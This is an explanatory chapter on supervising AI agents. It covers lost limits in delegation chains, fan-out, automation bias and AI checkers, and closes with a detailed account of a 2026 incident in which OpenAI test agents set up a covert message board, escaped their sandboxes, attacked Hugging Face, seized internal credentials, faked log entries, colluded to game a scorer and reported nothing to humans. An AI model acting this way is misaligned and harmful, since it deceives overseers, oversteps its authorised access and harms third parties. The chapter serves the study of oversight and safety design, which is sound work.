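This happened to SolarWinds, whose Orion software companies and governments used to manage their networks. Intruders added hidden code to Orion updates that the company signed and distributed in the spring of 2020. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then went further into the networks of a much smaller number, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The U.S. government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds learned of the hidden code only in December 2020, after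 the security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in on its own network.

The customers had followed security experts' advice to install signed updates promptly. The signature was genuine because the intruders had added their code while SolarWinds's systems were building the program, before the company signed it. Programmers reading the stored source code would therefore have found nothing wrong, much as with Thompson's corrupt compiler. Attestation would only have confirmed that customers were running the official version. Staged release might not have helped either, because the hidden code could wait up to two weeks before doing anything.

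An owner can make such an attack harder by building each update on two separate systems and comparing the results, or by requiring two people to approve a release. The machines can also have limits that no update can change, such as a maximum speed built into a robot's motor. These measures slow the owner down in an emergency. Exempting the order to stop would be risky. A thief can do less with it than with an order to install new software, but could still block much of a city by stopping 1,000 robotaxis at once.

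### How instructions change as agents pass them on

An order that reaches an agent intact can still change when the agent rewrites it for other agents. Suppose Fernhill's manager tells an agent to restock the salad shelves, but not to use the new supplier until she approves it. The agent then tells a helper agent to buy lettuce from the cheapest supplier, which is the new one, and leaves out the manager's restriction.

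*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI found that the agent had been working with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

The paper measures how often this sort of thing happens in 600 simulated office tasks. In each one, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions, such as sending a payment, for later approval. These are the averages for five models:

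| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Eight agents working as equals | 0.6% | 86% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels of supervisors | 11.7% | 98% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 99% |

Adding a third level of supervisors barely increased the amount of work completed but raised the rate of unauthorised actions by eight percentage points. With three levels, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1%. Arrangements with more levels also had more agents and handoffs, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding levels.

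A simple model of delegation assumes that each handoff loses the same small share of what the user intended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that at 3% per handoff, five handoffs lose 14% and ten lose 26%. But in tests by Xu and colleagues, more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, however many levels there were. Extra levels mainly gave agents more opportunities to act without the limit.

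When GPT-5.6 Sol passed instructions to copies of itself, it weakened or dropped the limit in 45% of tasks, but the copies still rarely took the forbidden action. When Sol supervised cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents instead, unauthorised actions occurred in 25% of tasks, compared with 1% for Sol alone under the same arrangements. Companies have a financial reason to choose that combination, and testing Sol by itself would not reveal the danger.

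Limits also disappear when a single agent summarises its own work, which agents do when a job involves more text than their model can handle. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can continue without the limits but needs the goal, which it can also often work out from its files. A limit may exist only in the conversation.

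An agent can do harm when it forgets a limit on what it may do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent cleaning up an inbox needed approval before deleting anything. After the agent summarised its work, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the limit. Repeating the limit after the summary cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so forgetting explained much of the problem but not all of it.

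Summaries of summaries are worse than summaries written from the full record. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents learn the hidden rules of 56 small games. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered them all, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters. The chain of eight did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. In the games where the chain lost the most, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds.

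Reports can also get lost on the way back up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a case in which a website refused to let a sub-agent open a page. The supervising agent didn't learn of the refusal and kept asking for the same information. A Fernhill agent in that position might ask a helper five times to check a price on a site that blocks it.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes tests in which agents told to copy instructions exactly still lost or badly degraded them after several delegations. It is safer to have ordinary software attach the manager's original words to every handoff.

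A separate program can also check each action against the original request before it happens. When Xu and colleagues tried this, unauthorised actions fell for every model, and the share of tasks completed fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tested the more commonly recommended approach of passing a list of permissions down the chain and letting each agent narrow it. That stopped every unauthorised action but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary ones, because agents removed permissions that later helpers needed. In these tests, users had always stated what they were reserving. If a manager never mentions the new supplier, the separate program has no instruction about it to enforce.

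## How many autonomous systems one person can supervise

A manager who forgot to mention the new supplier can still stop the order if someone notices it in time. Whether anyone does depends partly on how many agents each person supervises. Robotics researchers study this question using *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can run effectively at once.

### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person must then spend with the robot to restore its performance.

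fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone. The 1 represents the first robot.

Suppose Fernhill expands to 1,200 office agents, and each can run for 30 minutes before it needs two minutes of a supervisor's time. The fan-out, or number of agents one supervisor can handle, is 30/2 + 1 = 16, so Fernhill needs 1,200/16 = 75 supervisors.

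This version comes from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), which presents it as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. Olsen and Goodrich had earlier divided the sum of neglect time and interaction time by interaction time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which gives the same answer. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) replaced neglect time with *activity time*, which is how long a robot makes progress after an instruction, whether or not the person is still watching it.

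Olsen and Wood made the change because neglect times measured in advance were too high. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to avoid an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out.

If a Fernhill supervisor distrusts her agents and checks each one every ten minutes, her fan-out is only 10/2 + 1 = 6. If she trusts them too much and checks each one only once an hour, her fan-out rises to 31, but each agent will spend half its running time below standard.

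Agents that run longer don't necessarily raise the fan-out either, because they leave more work to review. An agent that runs for 300 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of checking still gives a fan-out of 16.

### When several agents need help at once

The formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, so a supervisor with 16 agents is busy every minute. In practice, several agents will sometimes need help at once, and at other times none will.

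A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. Assume that running times and helping times vary randomly around their averages of 30 and two minutes (both following an exponential distribution). With *N* agents, the share of time when the supervisor has nothing to do is

1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *k*)!] × (2/30)^*k*, summing over *k* from 0 to *N*.

With 16 agents, the supervisor is idle 14% of the time and busy the other 86%, so she handles 0.43 requests a minute. Each agent therefore gets her attention about once every 37.4 minutes. It spends 30 of those minutes running, two getting help and 5.4 waiting.

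| Agents per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,200 agents | Share of time busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 48% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 100 | 69% | 2.8 minutes |
| 16 | 75 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |
| 20 | 60 | 95% | 9.9 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under a 70% limit, each Fernhill supervisor should have no more than 12 agents, so the company needs 100 supervisors instead of 75.

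The model still treats agents' problems as independent. If a supplier's website fails and stops all 16 agents at once, the last one will wait half an hour, much as Waymo's taxis waited when the power cut caused their requests to arrive together. Fernhill could shorten ordinary queues by letting any free supervisor take the next request, but that supervisor would need extra time to learn what an unfamiliar agent had been doing, which also counts as interaction time.

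### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood tested their formula by having people search simulated mazes with 18 robots. In their first competition, eight people ran eight races each. On average, a person kept 1.5 of the simplest robots working at once, compared with 5.1 of those that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1.

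The researchers turned the test into races with cash prizes because some earlier volunteers had collected their pay without trying hard. Fan-out was much higher in the races. Salaried supervisors may be more like those earlier volunteers, so the race results probably overstate fan-out in everyday work.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones wait for an operator's attention. After up to two hours of training, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in one easier and one harder 30-minute session. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when it had to queue behind another, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

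Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the harder session, this cut the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used. If a Fernhill agent waits an average of three minutes for attention, the formula gives 30/(2 + 3) + 1 = 7 agents per supervisor, and the company needs 172 supervisors. Seven may be too low when agents are waiting in a queue, because the supervisor is helping other agents in the meantime. It is more reasonable when the delay occurs because nobody has noticed the problem.

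Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But designers can learn from the version that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, which led its users to concentrate on perfecting the schedule and overlook drones that needed help.

Sudden changes in the number of machines also cause trouble. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Viewers were less accurate when the group had just grown by eight or more, while changes of two made little difference. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could easily report a missing drone, so the task only measures how well people keep track. Still, a supervisor whose agents suddenly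 start dozens of helpers may face a similar problem.

### One commander and 100 vehicles

In a trial for DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, one person at a time directed a swarm of drones and ground vehicles that had more than 100 members at its largest. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the trial, which was the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. It took place at an army urban training site in November 2021, where two trained commanders worked in shifts, each wearing a virtual-reality headset.

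The commander directed the vehicles by giving commands, not by piloting them. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander gave a command to start it or one phase of it. During the mission, the commander could also order a *tactic*, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles found their own routes. Drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the conditions.

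Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from body sensors and a model of visual effort. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2% were in the range they classed as overload. Adams says these periods typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful moments, for example on a day with 29-mile-an-hour winds.

The paper answers its title question with "Yes!" That answer is fair for two trained people using a system designed for the purpose, on a site where printed tags stood in for bombs and enemies. But the workload figure doesn't show how many vehicles went wrong without the commander noticing. The commander also had help on the ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles in another OFFSET team: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field officer and support staff. That team's commander planned the mission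 but did not directly command the swarm.

The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs separate attention, whereas an OFFSET commander could instruct many vehicles at once. A Fernhill supervisor who could manage 16 groups of 20 agents, with two minutes for each group, could supervise 320 agents. This works only while all the agents in a group need the same instruction, because an agent with a different problem needs two minutes of separate attention.

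### What people do when they supervise AI agents

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic can see how people use the product, but it also benefits from showing that the agent can safely work unsupervised.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the agent studied typically worked alone for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest runs grew quickly, however, with the 99.9th percentile of run length rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

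A single instruction can also lead to many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed roughly 400,000 sessions, in which each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

New users let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or correct the agent, or because it was slow or doing too much. The interruptions show that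 people were paying some attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

When Claude Code asks permission for an action, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. This doesn't prove that people approve without looking, because most requests are probably harmless. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

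Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Such results are often signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. A closely related problem is complacency, in which people stop looking for faults in a machine that has usually worked. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval becoming a habit. But habit can't explain all the misses, since the testers missed about 83% even near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have cared less because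 the project wasn't their own.

An owner can make supervision worse by requiring human approval too often. The Fernhill employee who gets 400 alerts an hour has nine seconds for each. She can't judge a supplier contract in that time, though her approvals might look like compliance where the law requires human oversight.

### Asking less often and setting limits in advance

One response is to supervise *by exception*, so that agents handle routine work and people deal only with unusual cases. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones' software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Estimated capacity fell by 36% in this version, the smallest drop among the four versions. Operators still failed to notice some problems, including ones the software had not reported.

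Letting an agent proceed if no one objects within a time limit is particularly risky when requests have to queue. A Fernhill supervisor with 16 agents takes 5.4 minutes on average to reach one that needs her, so a 30-second limit would often expire before she had read the request. For actions that Fernhill can't undo, such as paying a new supplier, it is safer to treat no answer as a refusal, because the agent then has to wait but no money is lost.

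Someone also has to decide which cases are exceptional, and a rule that flags too much brings back the problem of false alarms. Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously than single commands, so Fernhill could ask its supervisors to approve a week's purchasing plan instead of 300 separate orders. The supervisors would still need another way to check how the agents carried out the plan.

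Limits set in advance need no attention while the agents run. Fernhill's gateway, for example, enforces its $10,000 daily limit whether or not anyone is watching. But people who are tired of being interrupted tend to set loose limits. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

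A company can reduce this problem by setting limits centrally and preventing individual employees from loosening them. But it still has to foresee what could go wrong. A daily spending limit, for example, would not stop an agent from sending Fernhill's customer list to a supplier.

### AI supervisors

Anthropic's own answer is *auto mode*, in which a model checks the agent's actions before they happen, except for some low-risk ones. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

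The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers, more than six times the share that people caught. Its performance did not change with session length. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

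The checker did less well on agents' real mistakes. In the earlier engineering tests, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite its history.

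If Fernhill appoints a model to watch 1,200 agents because people can't, someone has to watch the model too, since it may also make mistakes. A second model watching the first would need a third to watch it, and adding models doesn't help much if they all miss the same mistakes.

The usual reply is that checking can be easier than doing. An agent may search for hours to find a supplier that sells organic lettuce for under $20 a crate and delivers on Sundays, but a much simpler program can check a quote against those conditions in a second. So the supervisor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, and a chain of supervising programs can end with one simple enough for people to test thoroughly or even prove correct. Small programs already check AI-written proofs this way.

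This reply is convincing only when the owner can state what a good result looks like. Checking that a quote meets three conditions is easy, but checking that no other supplier was cheaper could take as long as the original search. Checking whether the manager would have wanted the order at all requires judging her intentions, and Anthropic's checker made most of its mistakes on questions of that kind.

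Fernhill can also limit the regress by measuring how often the checker misses forbidden orders. Each month, staff could plant 200 such orders among those it checks, with the gateway set to stop any from reaching a supplier. If the checker missed 34 of them, its true miss rate for orders like these would probably be between 12% and 23%. Fernhill could then decide whether that rate was acceptable for buying lettuce, or for signing contracts. The test would take a few days of staff time, whereas reviewing all 120,000 daily actions at two minutes each would take about 500 people. However, the test can cover only the kinds of mistake that staff have thought of.

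A person still has to decide the cases that the machines can't settle. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval. By then the user may have been doing something else for hours, and will need time to work out what the agent was trying to do before deciding whether to allow it. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

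## How copies came to act together without their owner's knowledge

Fernhill can plant forbidden orders to measure how often its checker makes a mistake. But it can't use this test to predict how many of its agents will go wrong on the same day, because that depends on how closely the agents' faults are linked.

### Why copies are not independent

A shared flaw can make all the copies fail on the same day, which almost never happens when copies fail independently. Real copies are somewhere between these two cases, and even a small shared risk makes them much more likely to fail together. The table covers 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious fault each day, and assumes that part of this risk comes from a flaw that all the copies share. Every row averages one fault a day.

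| Part of the risk that all copies share | Chance of ten or more faults on a given day | About how often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9 million | Once in 25,000 years |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 270 years |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 27 years |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | Once in five or six years |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | Once in three years |

Sharing 1% of the risk makes a mass failure about 90 times as likely. But testing one copy at a time would show the same 0.1% fault rate in every row, so Fernhill couldn't tell which row applies to its copies. To find out, it would have to put many copies through the same unusual situation at once, such as an order that no supplier can fill.

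*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures as one danger of relying on many similar systems. It divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which it defines as unwanted cooperation between systems.

Copies that can exchange messages can collude even if they don't all have the same flaw, because one copy can tell the others what it has discovered. Suppose one of Fernhill's 500 purchasing agents discovers that a supplier will skip the approval step for any order marked "urgent", and records this in a comments field that all the agents read. The other 499 can then use the trick too, though they might never have found it by themselves.

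At OpenAI in 2026, copies of the same model ran into the same kind of obstacle and found a way to exchange messages.

### May to early July: a message board and an outage

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. Each ran in its own sandbox, and many had no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

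By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet against the rules. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of this access. So some people at OpenAI knew of both problems about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. They found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop because they didn't think the problem was serious enough.

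The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

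### 7 to 20 July: the attack and its discovery

Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, Universal Time, and by that afternoon they were leaving each other messages again. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but most of the agents that used the new board were copies of a research model that had been in training while the old board existed, and rebuilding the store had not changed that model.

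Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about unusual use of credentials connected with the package store. Staff linked it to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face. While they investigated, agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and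 a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept on an outside service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records. The two companies compared this evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, 69 days after the first note between agents and nine days after the intrusion began.

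### What the independent investigators found

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at OpenAI, on terms that let the company remove non-public information from their report. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained false entries made by the agents, all apparently small tests. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors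 see.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 50,000, about 2.4% used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one from an agent that did. Sampling would probably have worked here, though it is a poor way to find a handful of bad runs among 141,006, as in Anthropic's review. A reviewer would still have had to spot the relevant passage in a transcript that could run to many millions of tokens.

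The agents' shared obstacle was that many of their tasks were impossible. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one particular flaw in a program, but the flaw doesn't always allow this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They got this idea from the published paper on ExploitGym. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

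Hundreds of agents therefore worked from a single mistaken belief. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking mainly for clues about the scoring program. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't easily tell the others whether the answer had passed. The agents did correct some other mistakes. For example, one predicted when the next wave of computer restarts would come, and others quickly showed it was wrong.

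The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They caught some of its errors late, expect that others remain, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Computing for the work cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. The totals for agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of the agents' behavior, because the investigators could check the totals against the board.

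### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined. The newcomer had a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts", then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments sent on the board while it was active.

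Many of those agents passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. Different agents, including the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, took the lead in organising the attack.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They named an owner for each shared resource, asked each other to hold off on certain actions, and let each other veto proposals. One agent created a mailbox for its messages, and about five hours later another copy did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox.

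After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help agents with different tasks, though an owner might have expected each to pursue only its own score. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run risky experiments. An agent whose experiment went wrong would almost certainly fail its task, but the others could still learn from the result.

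The group was often badly organised. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and complained about it on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". It could succeed anyway because hundreds of agents were trying different approaches, and when one agent succeeded, the others could copy it.

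Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at about the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know what it was. OpenAI is very unlikely to have stopped them in response to the attack, which it didn't yet know about.

### Taking goals from other copies

One agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted in its reasoning that its instructions covered only the test target, and it paused. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though the second agent had no more authority than it did.

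Others followed the group's example without waiting for an order. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack.

Most agents seem to have joined because the attack appeared to serve an aim they already had, and they found the opportunity and the tools on the board. Direct orders seem to have mattered less. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, some of which had several motives, 97 were interested in the scoring program, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so this explanation depends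 on their being roughly right.

OpenAI thinks its training encouraged this behaviour. It teaches models to delegate work and exchange information through an approved tool, which is useful when agents share a task. During training, some agents without that tool started to communicate in other ways. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The overall rate stayed about the same, so an owner who tracked only that rate would have missed the increase.

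The agents' instructions and surrounding software also made a difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software from its customer products. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the number of agents using the board had also fallen by a factor of 100, from 1,200 to 12, the number of possible pairs of collaborators would have fallen from about 719,000 to 66. Those 12 agents could still have found each other and shared a discovery.

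### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One wrote: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another kept using stolen access to Hugging Face but decided not to restart or delete its servers. According to OpenAI, a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Agents occasionally restrained each other. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found a way into Hugging Face's systems.

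These refusals did OpenAI little good because no agent told a human. The investigators used software to search all the transcripts for agents that considered raising the alarm, and found between three and six, none of which did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. One agent that found a private key called for urgent containment, but posted the message on the board, where only other agents would read it.

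A single report could have been enough. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would have been 99.8%. But copies trained in the same way are likely to share a tendency not to report, so 1,200 of them may be hardly more likely to produce a report than one. Fernhill could give its agents a simple way to reach a person and tell every agent to use it when others break the rules. It should then test whether they use it.

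### Why the signals did not add up

OpenAI's staff had noticed the board in late May and on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about it. They treated the outage as a break-in and repaired the damage. The intruders were agents that OpenAI itself had started, and it soon started more of them on the same kind of test. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

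OpenAI had the same problem as Fernhill had with its shared purchasing password, because many research jobs used one login for the package store. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs after the outage. But agents could leave messages in the rebuilt store without logging in, so the change did not give each agent its own identity. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board with actions in the transcripts to find out which agent had written each message.

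The best evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, where one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The alerts of June and July came from security tools, which can detect unusual traffic or use of credentials but not what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents most likely to attack something ran with fewer safeguards than its customers' agents.

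Executives did receive one general warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed them months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

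The emails don't show that executives knew about the message board, but they show that ignorance was only part of the problem. The leaders who handled the outage lacked facts that others in the company had. But the on-call staff on 27 June had the main facts and let the test continue, and the executives had a clear warning that monitoring was weak. This supports Tucker and colleagues' view that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight. However, careless oversight doesn't explain why over 90% of the agents on the board joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of scope. OpenAI's findings about its training are better evidence on that point and support the UN panel's concern.

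### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detection that early is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers. A day would also have been enough time to act, since on 19 July staff began stopping the tests within five and a half hours.

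But for its review of the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It does not make clear whether the deployed monitor includes those improvements. If it does, the result shows only that the monitor can recognise an incident its designers had already studied. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so a monitor that caught the first messages might have flagged thousands of harmless ones too. A fairer test would be to leave the monitor unchanged while outsiders invented new ways for agents to work together, and count how many of these it caught and how many harmless runs it flagged.

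An alarm is also no use if nobody stops the agents. Staff would have learned little from an alert that agents had set up a message board, because responders had already worked out most of this on 27 June. The monitor might have shown more of what the agents intended, which could have persuaded someone to act, but the events before the attack give little reason to assume so. The observation in May led to no effective response, and the alert in June did not stop the test. The outage in July led to repairs and a pause, but testing resumed within days.

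OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses this weakness more directly than the monitor does. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. Someone still has to decide which alerts are severe, and staff may feel pressure to choose a lower category when a pause would delay a release.

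## Self-copying programs and malware that outran their makers

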